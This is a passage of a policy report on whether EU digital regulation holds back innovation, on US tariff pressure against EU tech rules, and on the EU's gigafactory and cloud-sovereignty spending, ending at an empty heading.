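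Draghi described regulation as one of several causes, although politicians often cite his report as if regulation were the only one. He found that European universities produced good research, but that companies commercialised only about a third of the inventions universities patented. Start-ups met national barriers when they tried to expand and could not raise enough money, and almost 30 percent of those that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad. He also counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

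Bruegel objected that he had measured digital industries too narrowly, at 5.5 percent of the EU's economy, because digital technology matters to every sector. If that is right, slow adoption of software by banks and hospitals may hurt Europe's economy as much as the lack of a company like Google.

### Bradford's reply

Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect," answered the critics in a 2024 law review article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*. She argued that Europe had fallen behind before it adopted most of its digital rules, and for reasons that would remain if it repealed them.

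- The single market is incomplete. Suppose a Portuguese health app must spend €300,000 on translation, tax and legal advice for each new country. Reaching the other 26 would cost almost €8 million, while an American competitor can reach 340 million people before it faces a similar problem.
- European capital is scarce. Venture investment averaged 0.2 percent of GDP a year in the EU over the past decade and 0.7 percent in the United States, as Jia and colleagues report. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11.
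- Bankruptcy punishes failure. An American can often clear personal debts within months, whereas Germans had to wait up to six years until a 2020 reform cut this to three. Founders who risk years of debt have more reason to take a safe job.
- Europe attracts fewer skilled migrants. Immigrants helped to found more than half of America's billion-dollar start-ups, some of them Europeans such as the Irish brothers who built the payments company Stripe in California.

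*Deep pockets, DeepSeek, and the EU's digital drift*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, identifies Europe's fragmented market and weak venture capital as main obstacles, although it also describes European firms as bearing a heavier regulatory burden.

The timing mostly supports Bradford. Amazon dates from 1994, Google from 1998 and Facebook from 2004, and Amazon began selling cloud computing in 2006. The GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act all came later. However, some European rules were in place while these companies were growing. The EU had a data protection directive from 1995 and stricter rules on online privacy from 2002, and economists found that the 2002 rules made online advertising less effective. The newer laws could still be widening a gap that predates them, especially in AI, where the leading companies are young.

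Evidence from European countries outside the EU also gives Bradford some support. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR almost unchanged after Brexit but never had to apply the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act or the AI Act. It attracts more venture capital than any EU country, yet it has no cloud provider or AI developer comparable in size to the American ones. Google bought the country's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, in 2014.

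Switzerland never adopted the GDPR, although Swiss firms must follow it when they serve EU customers. The country's own modernised privacy law took effect only in 2023. Switzerland has excellent technical universities and a large Google engineering office but no large internet platform. These comparisons are weak tests because Britain has been outside the EU's rules for only a few years and Switzerland has nine million people, too few to support a large platform at home. Still, they suggest that being outside EU regulation is not enough to produce large internet platforms.

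Bradford is less convincing when she separates regulation from fragmentation, because much of the fragmentation consists of differences in regulation. The GDPR was supposed to replace national privacy laws with one text, but national authorities interpret it differently. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a German university hospital that shared very little medical data because compliance was complex, while Dutch and Austrian practice seemed more supportive. A start-up can suffer from 27 versions of a rule even if each version is reasonable.

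### Products withheld from Europe

American companies have launched several products later in the EU than elsewhere.

| Product | First launch | Arrival in the EU | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot (now Gemini) | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish privacy authority |
| Meta's Threads, a rival to X | July 2023 | December 2023 | Uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act |
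| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act's duty to open features to rivals |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Compliance with local rules |
| Live translation through Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | The same duty under the Digital Markets Act |

The law clearly caused the Bard delay, since Google had planned to launch in June and the Irish authority said Google had not given it enough information. Sora was also late in Britain and Switzerland, where the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act do not apply, so those laws cannot be the only reasons for its delay.

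Apple's case is more ambiguous. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on Macs months before they could use it on iPhones. The Digital Markets Act covers the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, so it must have influenced Apple's decision. But Apple later released the feature on iPhones with the same law in force, so the law had never prohibited it. Apple could have launched earlier and argued with the Commission about access for rivals, as it has over its app store. It also had an interest in making Europeans notice the disadvantages of the Act, which in September 2025 it asked the EU to repeal.

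In 2024 Meta withheld its newest AI models, which could interpret images as well as text, from the EU. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, while Martens attributes the decision to the Irish regulator's objections to training on Europeans' posts. Meta's licences for the Llama 3.2 image models and for Llama 4 excluded companies based in the EU, so a Munich start-up could not build on models that were free to its American competitors. But under the same laws, Mistral, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba all released open models in Europe that could read images. Meta's particular legal exposure, and perhaps its wish to change the rules, explain its decision better than a general legal obstacle would.

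When Hemmadi asked Vestager in 2024 whether such decisions put European companies at a disadvantage, she said she would be more worried about countries that don't protect customers' data. She added that a company that leaves a market leaves it open to someone else. The delays in the table lasted between two and six months, a minor inconvenience for most consumers but a bigger problem for software developers, because a model can be out of date within a year.

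### Mistral and other European AI firms

Mistral is the EU's strongest developer of general-purpose models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. A month later OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, more than 35 times as much. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in February 2026 that its sales were running at more than $400 million a year. The company has since been borrowing to build its own data centre near Paris and plans another in Sweden, so that it depends less on American cloud providers.

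Much of Mistral's appeal is that its customers, including the French armed forces, can run its models on their own machines and under European law. The fear of dependence that led governments to regulate American companies has therefore also brought business to a European one.

Other European firms have grown quickly without competing to build the largest models. Black Forest Labs, based in Freiburg, Germany, makes image generators and was valued at $3.25 billion in December 2025. Lovable, a Swedish company whose software lets people build websites and apps by describing them, was valued at $6.6 billion the same month, about two years after its founding. Both had to comply with the GDPR from the start, so the law does not prevent a European start-up from growing fast, though it may still deter others.

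European AI firms complain about both rules and markets. Mistral and the other companies that wanted the AI Act paused objected mainly that EU rules were unclear and overlapped. Thousands of founders and investors have also signed a petition for "EU Inc", a single European company form that would spare them from dealing with each country's company law. Limited funding also holds European AI firms back. According to Martens, the EU attracted only 6 percent of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024.

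Successful founders also have few ways to stay independent. CCIA's *Study Finds Europe's Digital Regulation Targeting the U.S. Didn't Help Europe* (2026) examined 2,276 European start-ups backed by venture capital whose investors had cashed out or lost their money between 2015 and 2024. Buyers acquired 70 percent of them, 24 percent closed and only 6 percent listed on a stock exchange. CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, presents this as evidence that the Digital Markets Act did not help start-ups, but the data cannot show that because gatekeepers had to comply only from March 2024. The figures are better evidence that Europe's shallow stock markets leave growing companies little alternative to selling themselves, often to American buyers.

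## American trade retaliation

Since 2025 the United States has used tariffs and the threat of more to press the EU to soften its technology rules. Most of the threats over digital policy rely on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which answers to the president, investigate another country's practices and punish them without going to an international court.

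### How a Section 301 case works

To retaliate under Section 301, the Office of the United States Trade Representative needs to find that a foreign practice burdens American commerce and is unjustifiable, discriminatory or unreasonable. An unjustifiable practice violates American rights under international law. A discriminatory one might treat American firms worse than local firms. An unreasonable practice only has to be unfair, so the EU could lose a Section 301 case over a law that violates no treaty. *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* (Küsters, 2026) points out that the United States has never formally challenged the Digital Markets Act (DMA) at the World Trade Organization.

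The case against France's digital services tax shows the steps, with most of the dates from USTR's *Section 301*.

1. The office opens the case by publishing a notice that describes the practice and invites comments. It also asks the foreign government for talks. The French notice appeared on 16 July 2019.
2. Companies, trade groups and governments send comments and testify at a public hearing. This one took place on 19 August.
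3. The office decides whether the practice meets the legal test, normally within 12 months. It published its report on France on 2 December 2019 and its formal finding four days later.
4. The office proposes a penalty and takes comments on that too. It held a second hearing on 7 January 2020.
5. The office can then impose tariffs on goods, charge fees on foreign services, restrict those services or settle. In July 2020 it announced a 25 percent tariff on French cosmetics, handbags and soap worth about $1.3 billion a year, but it suspended the tariff in January 2021 before any importer had paid it.

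French handbag makers had nothing to do with the tax. Feng (2026), a journalist at the Chinese business news service Yicai, quotes the trade specialist Yan Guangpu, who thinks Section 301 is so damaging because it lets Washington answer a rule on technology companies by hurting unrelated exporters. Those exporters then have a reason to lobby their own government against the rule.

The procedure delays retaliation more than it restricts the outcome. In March 2026 the office began investigating whether 60 economies did enough to keep out goods made with forced labour. It imposed tariffs on all 60 in July, little more than four months later.

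### Why Section 301 became the main tool

In April 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world under a 1977 emergency-powers law that seemed to let him announce a tariff and collect it within days, with no hearing. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law did not authorise tariffs.

The administration used another law to impose a temporary 10 percent import tax, which expired on 24 July. Meanwhile, it opened two sets of Section 301 cases to replace the lost tariffs, according to Wiley Rein's *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations Into Structural Excess Capacity* (2026). One set covered forced labour and the other excess factory capacity in 16 economies.

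The forced-labour tariff raises the total duty on EU goods to at least 10 percent, according to EY's *Trade Talking Points* (2026). A product with an ordinary duty of 4 percent is charged another 6 percentage points, and one with a duty of 12 percent is charged nothing extra. The excess-capacity case took longer. In late November the office found against 14 economies, including the EU, and proposed a 15 percent tariff on many European goods, with an option of 20 percent, to start no earlier than 2027. EUalive's *U.S. proposes new Section 301 tariffs on EU and 13 other partners* (2026) quotes the economist Chang Pao-Li, who thinks these tariffs have a firmer legal basis than the emergency ones. President Biden kept many of the Section 301 tariffs that Trump put on Chinese goods in his first term.

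Trump imposed his 50 percent tariffs on steel and aluminium under a national-security law that the ruling did not affect, so he could keep using them as leverage over European digital rules without opening a new case.

### From complaints to threats

The Obama administration objected to European technology policy but did not retaliate. In August 2016 the US Treasury criticised the Commission's state aid investigations of American companies' tax arrangements and said it was considering possible responses. Six days later the Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion from Apple. Under Biden, the United States and the EU discussed technology policy in the Trade and Technology Council, which ITIF considers a failure.

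In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, a month after returning to office, Trump described EU digital regulation as a threat to American commercial interests and told officials to consider tariffs in response. On 27 July he and Ursula von der Leyen agreed a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent.

The joint statement of 21 August 2025, which set out the deal's details, included a promise "to address unjustified digital trade barriers", as GMF's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* notes. Both sides could accept this wording because each had its own view of which barriers were unjustified. The Commission said its digital laws were not part of the deal. CCIA's *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025) counted 67 European digital barriers, adopted or proposed.

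Four days after the statement, Trump threatened countries that kept digital taxes or rules with "substantial additional tariffs" and limits on exports of American chips. He also accused the EU of giving China's largest technology companies a "complete pass", according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*. This was wrong because the EU had already designated ByteDance a gatekeeper, and Ireland had fined its app TikTok €530 million that May. On 5 September, after the Commission fined Google over advertising technology, Trump threatened the EU with a Section 301 case (Fortnam 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*).

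On 24 November 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, met European ministers in Brussels and said Washington could lower its steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU took a softer approach to digital rules (Corlin 2025, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called this blackmail, according to razomua.media's *EU commissioner accuses US of blackmail over EU digital rules*.

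On 16 December the USTR's office threatened "fees or restrictions on foreign services". Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists some of the companies the office named as beneficiaries of open access to the American market: DHL, SAP, Amadeus, Capgemini, Publicis and Mistral. These firms were a more logical target than winemakers because the dispute was over services, which they sell. But Mistral was one of the companies most critical of EU regulation, and a fee on its American sales would have hurt a European rival to OpenAI without costing the Commission anything.

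In April 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the US and the EU were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, told Euronews that month, "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation". Both statements can be true, because the Commission can discuss how it enforces a law without changing the text.

On 15 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine unless France dropped its digital tax. Later that month he threatened the same rate on imports from EU countries that were planning new digital taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). The EU approved its side of the Turnberry deal in June, but Parliament added a safeguard that would end the deal and let the EU retaliate if American tariffs went above 15 percent.

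In July, 25 members of the House of Representatives urged Trump to open a Section 301 case over the DMA and the Digital Services Act. The Commission fined Google €890 million on 23 July. The next day, Trump said that the United States would immediately investigate EU trade practices, that the EU's penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that he expected to impose a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

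### What followed the July announcement

The Office of the US Trade Representative has to publish a notice to open a Section 301 case, so a presidential post is not enough. It published one on 18 June 2026, when it opened a separate case against Germany over medicines. By early December it had apparently published none about EU fines or digital rules, so there was no finding or tariff on those grounds.

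In mid-October, the Commission told EU governments that the United States had renewed its warning that steel tariffs would stay unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. POLITICO reported this, citing two unnamed people, and Penfrat (2026), a digital-rights campaigner, quoted the report.

The November finding on excess capacity may also explain why a separate digital case has not been urgent. Under the proposal, the office could raise the EU's rate from 15 to 20 percent if it found continuing talks and existing commitments "unsatisfactory". The EU's commitments include the promise on digital barriers, so the office might be able to punish Europe over digital policy without proving a digital case against it. The Commission denied that Europe was a source of overcapacity. Bernd Lange, chair of the European Parliament's trade committee, called the finding "absurd".

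### Did the pressure change enforcement?

The Commission continued to act against American companies after each threat.

| American threat or demand | What the Commission did soon afterwards |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025: memorandum on foreign fines and digital rules | 23 April: fined Apple and Meta €700 million in total |
| 25 August 2025: tariffs and chip export limits | 5 September: fined Google €2.95 billion |
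| 24 November 2025: steel tariffs tied to digital rules | 5 December: fined X €120 million |
| 16 December 2025: fees or limits on European services | January 2026: opened an investigation into Grok on X |
| 24 July 2026: Section 301 investigation announced | 31 August: placed ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the strictest online content rules |

The table cannot show what the Commission would have done without the threats, and there is some evidence of delay. In September 2025 news agencies reported that Šefčovič's objections had held up the Google advertising decision for several days. In the early DMA cases, the Commission fined Apple and Meta about ten months after sending its preliminary findings, but took about 16 months to fine Google over its search results. Google was offering changes during that period, and officials may have wanted to test them. Küsters cites a report that commissioners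 had stopped a substantial fine because of American pressure, but the source was an opinion article by Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which wants tougher enforcement.

It is also unclear whether American pressure reduced the fines. Each DMA fine was less than 0.3 percent of the company's annual worldwide turnover, though the Act allows up to 10 percent. But the Commission imposed no DMA fines before Trump's return, so nobody knows what it would otherwise have charged. The Google advertising fine, imposed under older competition law eleven days after a tariff threat, was more than three times as large as any single company's DMA fine.

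Küsters tried to measure the effect with a database of official DMA documents. He compared the ten and a half months before Trump's inauguration, starting in March 2024 when the main duties began to apply, with the sixteen and a half months after it. The Commission published 18 percent more documents a month in the later period, but its formal decisions fell 37 percent, from 1.34 a month to 0.85. Records of workshops with outside groups fell from twelve to four.

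These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The monthly rates imply only about 14 decisions in each period. The earlier period includes March 2024, when the Commission opened five investigations at once. If the database counts those as five decisions, leaving them out would make the two rates almost identical. The first round of workshops also took place that month, because gatekeepers had just filed their first compliance reports. Küsters says that his results fit political pressure but do not prove it, and that the database is selective. His data end in May 2026, before the order on WhatsApp, the instructions on Android and search data, and the Google fine.

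Officials' private remarks are clearer evidence of caution. In *EU To Dilute Digital Act Despite Tough Words-Officials*, Thomas reported in November 2025 that officials expected the Commission to keep trying to calm American concerns, despite Ribera's calls for a tougher line. American pressure has therefore probably affected when the Commission acts, and perhaps how much it fines companies, but it has not changed the DMA or stopped the main cases. In its April 2026 review, the Commission concluded that the DMA needed no revision.

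A delay for trade reasons would be hard to challenge in court. The Commission may choose which cases to take first, but the treaty requires it to act independently, and judges can annul a decision it made mainly for an improper purpose. A rival would need to prove the motive. Küsters notes that rivals have no formal right to complain under the DMA or to see the case documents, so they would struggle to do this. He wants an independent authority to take over enforcement.

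### The American and European arguments

The United States complains that the DMA covers mostly American companies, but it also objects to what the Commission orders those companies to do. On the day of the Google fine, Greer called the Commission's orders on Android and search a "de facto forced technology transfer" in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). The orders do force Google to share something valuable that it built. But the US Justice Department had already won its own case against Google, and in September 2025 an American judge ordered the company to give qualified rivals some of its search data.

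Greer also said Google's fines added up to more than 2 percent of the EU's budget. The figure appears to compare the €3.84 billion in fines from 2025 and 2026 with a single year's budget.

The argument about reciprocity is stronger because European service companies sell freely in the United States. Some Democrats also think the EU has singled out American firms. According to CEPA, Representative Lou Correa of California complained in December 2025 that the EU had put a "target on the backs" of these firms.

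The Commission replies that its rules cover every company that operates in the EU and that a government may regulate its own market. The United States also does this, as when a 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. European officials see the demand on steel as a breach of the Turnberry truce, according to Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. This complaint has some force, but the EU made it harder to argue that digital rules have no place in trade talks when it promised to address digital barriers.

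The threats may also make simpler rules harder to pass. CEPA reports that officials in Brussels and national capitals privately think the attacks hinder their own efforts to cut regulation, because politicians do not want to appear to obey Washington.

### The anti-coercion instrument

The anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, allows the EU to respond when a foreign country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a change in European policy. The Commission proposed the law after Trump's first-term tariff threats, and the plan gained support when China blocked Lithuanian goods in a dispute over Taiwan.

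The Commission has up to four months to examine a case. National governments then decide by qualified majority, normally within eight weeks, whether the conduct amounts to coercion, and the EU tries to negotiate. If talks fail, it can impose tariffs, restrict foreign services, keep companies out of public contracts or limit their intellectual property rights. These measures would let the EU retaliate against American services. The United States had a surplus of $107.6 billion in digitally delivered trade with the euro area in 2024, according to CCIA.

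The EU had apparently not used the instrument by early December 2026. It came closest in January, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland. President Macron wanted to use the instrument, but Trump withdrew the threat within days.

The EU has also held back its ordinary countermeasures. In July 2025 it prepared tariffs and other limits on €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them after the Turnberry deal. It extended the suspension on 31 July 2026, a week after Trump announced the investigation.

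The July post looks like a good case for using the instrument, because Trump threatened a tariff and demanded that Europe reverse its decisions. The steel dispute is less clear, since an offer to lower an existing tariff is harder to call coercion than a threat to raise one. But the main obstacles to using it are political. Germany fears for its exports, and France, which has been more willing to confront Washington, has aircraft, wine and luxury goods to protect. Many governments also depend on American military support, including for Ukraine.

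Restricting American cloud services or software would also hurt European hospitals, factories and ministries that have no ready substitute. The EU's strongest legal tool would therefore do Europe the most harm in the markets where it depends most on American suppliers, and countermeasures cannot reduce that dependence.

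## The turn to public money since 2025

Since early 2025 the EU has tried to reduce its dependence on American suppliers by paying for computing capacity in Europe and changing what governments buy. It has firmly committed a small part of the money it has announced, and most of the rest depends on private investors and the EU's next budget.

### Why governments changed their minds

Mario Draghi's September 2024 report had called for an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of public and private investment a year. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House that they would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres through a project called Stargate. The money was private, but it made European plans look small. In the same week the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower cost, which encouraged Europeans who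 thought a latecomer could still catch up. In March Germany loosened its constitutional limit on borrowing and created a €500 billion infrastructure fund.

The sanctions on the International Criminal Court and Trump's demand for Greenland then led countries that had treated cloud computing as an ordinary market to see it as a security question. By July 2026, 18 member states had signed an agreement to buy AI computing time jointly, according to Agence Europe. Six of the seven countries whose finance ministers had warned against a subsidy race in January 2023 signed it (the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland and Slovakia), and Austria did not.

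The joint scheme addresses part of policymakers' old worry about subsidies. One EU body runs a single competition with the same ceilings everywhere, so a rich country cannot easily outbid its neighbours. A government that wants to pay more than the EU does must clear the extra money under state aid law.

### The €200 billion announced in Paris

Ursula von der Leyen announced the InvestAI plan at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 and said it would mobilise €200 billion for AI.

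The larger part, €150 billion, came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. Its investors said they had earmarked the money for AI in Europe over five years. None of it was public money, and an earmark does not bind anyone to invest. Some of these investors would have invested in European AI anyway, and nobody published a baseline to show how much of the money was additional.

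The other €50 billion was the EU's own contribution, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The Commission said the first money would come from existing programmes, such as those for research and digital technology, and that countries could add some of their regional funds. Most of the €50 billion was therefore a target for the investment that public money would attract.

In Paris, the €20 billion for gigafactories was the size of a European fund. By July 2026, it was the private investment that the Commission hoped to attract with up to €10 billion of public money. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, pointed out that only about €1 billion of the public money was committed. That is 0.5 percent of the €200 billion announced in Paris. It comes from the EU's existing budget, and national governments have to add at least as much.

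### How the gigafactory scheme works

Regulation 2026/150, which the Council adopted in January 2026, gave responsibility for AI gigafactories to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the regulation let governments support a site by paying part of the construction cost or by promising to buy computing time worth the same amount.

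EuroHPC chose to commit in advance to buying computing time rather than give a grant during construction. A grant would reduce what the builders have to borrow, but taxpayers would lose the money if the site failed. With a purchase commitment, the public pays only once the site is running. The private consortium must raise the full cost in advance, although it can show its lenders a guaranteed customer.

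The EU may pay at most 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating countries must contribute at least as much. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) define that equipment as chips, storage, networks, racks, their cooling and power supply, and the basic software. The consortium pays for the building, the general utilities, the electricity and the staff.

The tender asks for four medium sites and three large ones.

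| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money committed per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site from the next budget | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| EU total for all sites of this size | up to €2 billion | up to €3 billion |

The EU total is therefore €5 billion, of which €1 billion is committed and €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034. With matching national funds, the public total is €10 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend about that much every week in 2026.

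The gigafactories could need far fewer new chips than the Commission suggested. In Paris it spoke of about 100,000 of the latest chips per site, but the tender's targets are in units of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. The tender compares chips using a formula that combines calculating speed with the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and by that formula one Nvidia B200, a newer chip, equals roughly three H100s. A large gigafactory could therefore meet its final target with little more than 30,000 B200s.

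A consortium bidding for an AI gigafactory must have a lead member under European control and a site in the EU. Independent experts score the bids on technical quality, finances, size and price. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, member states have no role in the selection, partly so that nobody can attribute the choice to a national government. Attribution matters because state aid law covers only advantages that result from a state's own decision.

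Winners then have up to 18 months to open their sites. The public pays in instalments over the following five years, buying both computing time and finished services. At a medium site, half the computing time goes to platforms where researchers and developers can train models, and half to ready-made AI services for public offices and small firms.

### A €4 billion site

EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Suppose a consortium plans a medium site for €4 billion, of which 60 percent, or €2.4 billion, is for computing equipment. It installs a third of the equipment at the start and the rest during the expansion. Suppose also that the 17 percent limit applies to the equipment bought in each phase.

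1. The opening phase needs €800 million of equipment, and 17 percent of that is €136 million. The tender's ceiling for this phase is €100 million, so the EU pays €100 million.
2. The host country matches it. Together they pay €200 million, or €40 million a year for five years.
3. The expansion needs another €1.6 billion of equipment, and 17 percent of that is €272 million. This is below the €400 million ceiling. With the national share, the public pays €544 million.
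4. The total is €744 million, almost 19 percent of the cost of the site. Only €200 million of it, or 5 percent, is certain when the consortium signs the contract.

If computing equipment made up 75 percent of the cost, the public total would rise to €880 million, or 22 percent. In either case the consortium has to find other customers for most of the site's capacity.

Deutsche Telekom, the most prominent potential German bidder, says this is too little. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November 2026 that the scheme had originally promised 30 to 35 percent utilisation, but that this now referred only to the computing share, as Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft*. He put the real figure at 10 to 15 percent and said his investors could not finance that. Calculations give results within both of his ranges. Twice 17 percent is 34 percent, and if five years of electricity, staff and maintenance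 cost another €1.5 billion in the example above, the public's €744 million would cover about 14 percent of the total.

Höttges also said that operators would have to keep 60 percent of their capacity free for public users. This is harder to reconcile with the tender, in which 60 percent is the share of the public's own computing time at large sites that goes to development platforms.

### Postponed deadlines and the known bidders

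The call opened on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. Consortia usually submit large bids in the last days, so the lack of offers three weeks before the deadline proves little. A more informative postponement came on 5 November, when EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished the budget procedures they needed to promise their share. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the December date for large sites.

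The first, informal round in 2025 drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. Those proposals cost little to make. Far fewer companies have publicly committed to a formal bid, and EuroHPC had apparently not published a list of bidders by early December.

The most detailed plan comes from northern Europe. Nokia, the Swedish telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the Estonian energy-storage maker Skeleton formed a group called AI Gigafactory Northern, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). Their project would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The tender allows linked sites if at least one reaches 75,000 chips, and smaller sites then receive public money in proportion to their share of the chips.

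Germany has several contenders, but their plans are less certain. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. In August the cloud provider Polarise (2026) said it intended to join a consortium. In November Telekom had still not decided whether to invest. On 4 December Seyfferth (2026), citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reported in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* that the telecoms company Vodafone and the web-hosting company Ionos had left a consortium led by the construction company Hochtief.

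Glenn Lockwood, an American supercomputing specialist, also lists plans by Telefónica in Spain and by Scaleway in France. EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027, but the new deadline leaves little time to do that for medium sites.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The gigafactories cover only one kind of computing. Ministries, hospitals and city councils spend far more on ordinary cloud services. The Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed on 3 June 2026, is mainly meant to change how they buy these services. It grew out of the Commission's April 2025 plan, which aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

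The proposal defines four levels of sovereignty for cloud services. Stricter levels leave less room for a foreign owner or a foreign law to affect the service. Public bodies would assess a contract's risks and ask for a level that fits them. A city library's events calendar could run on almost any cloud, because little harm would result if it went offline or a foreign court obtained its data, while a tax authority's records would need a much stricter level.

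The Commission had already tried a similar scale on its own purchases. In October 2025 it opened a €180 million tender for cloud services and graded each offer by its degree of European control. Near the bottom of the scale, EU law formally applied but non-Europeans controlled the technology. At the top, Europeans controlled the whole service and depended on no foreign supplier for any critical part.

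Many services fall between these extremes. In France, Orange and Capgemini jointly run Bleu, which sells Microsoft's cloud software from French data centres, and Thales has a similar arrangement with Google. A French operator holds the customer's data, so an American warrant served on Microsoft would be harder to enforce, but the software still needs updates from the United States. Much of the Act's effect on the market will depend on how high such services can rank.

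A stricter level usually costs more. Suppose a health ministry can buy a service for €10 million a year from an American provider or €12 million from a European one, and a sudden loss of the service would cost hospitals €200 million. If the European contract removes a 1 percent yearly risk of that loss, it saves €2 million a year on average, which equals the extra cost. If the true risk is 0.1 percent, the ministry overpays by €1.8 million a year. Before 2025 most officials would have put the risk close to zero. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court raised it, but nobody can say by how much, and a ministry would be in the court's position only if Washington sanctioned its country.

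The proposal is still before Parliament and the Council, so the levels could change.

### Revising the Chips Act

The June package also included a revision of the European Chips Act of 2023, which allowed large subsidies for chip factories and aimed to raise Europe's share of world production to 20 percent by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited a Commission forecast that the share would reach only 11.7 percent by then. The Commission controlled only about 5 percent of the roughly €86 billion that the plan was supposed to bring in, and the rest depended on governments and companies.

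In July 2025 Intel cancelled the largest project, a plant in Magdeburg for which Germany had promised almost €10 billion, because the company lacked customers and money. TSMC's subsidised factory in Dresden is still going ahead, but it will make chips mainly for cars and industrial machines, and none of the most advanced processors that a gigafactory needs.

All 27 governments nevertheless called for a new Chips Act in September 2025. Parliament and the Council must approve the revision, and much of any new money would have to come from the next EU budget. Intel's withdrawal suggests that lawmakers should pay more attention to who will buy the chips. Gigafactories could be among the buyers, because the tender encourages bidders to introduce European-designed processors during the expansion phase. But bidders can decide for themselves, and they will probably choose Nvidia's chips unless a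 European one performs about as well.

### Will anyone use the gigafactories?

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, warned that the gigafactories could become "cathedrals in the desert". Italians coined the phrase for the big state-backed factories built in the poor south of their country after the Second World War, which attracted few suppliers or customers to the area. European AI companies mostly adapt existing models, so they may not need 100,000 chips in one place.

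The best evidence of European industrial demand is the AI data centre that Deutsche Telekom opened in Munich in February 2026 at a cost of about €1 billion. By November Telekom had sold all the capacity to customers including Siemens and Daimler Truck, and was doubling the number of chips. The expanded site will use 20 megawatts of power, which is within the 15 to 30 megawatts that the tender expects of a medium gigafactory at its opening but only a sixth of the 120 megawatts that such a gigafactory must reach later. Munich is therefore good evidence that the first phase can find users, but it does little to show whether the second can.

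Ferri Abolhassan, a senior Telekom manager, said that money, land and even electricity were available, and that the hard part was finding enough paying customers. The two-phase design reduces this risk because the EU has not yet promised any money for the expansion. It also weakens the guarantee meant to persuade investors, because they have to plan a full-size site while most of the public money remains uncertain.

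Open Future also objects to the choice of technology. It argues that paying for very large sites before the demand exists pushes European AI towards development that needs such sites. Spending on smaller and more specialised models might suit European companies better. The large sites can also run many small jobs for ordinary users, and the tender requires them to offer this, but smaller centres could do that work too and would be easier to fill.

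### American chips, customers and investors

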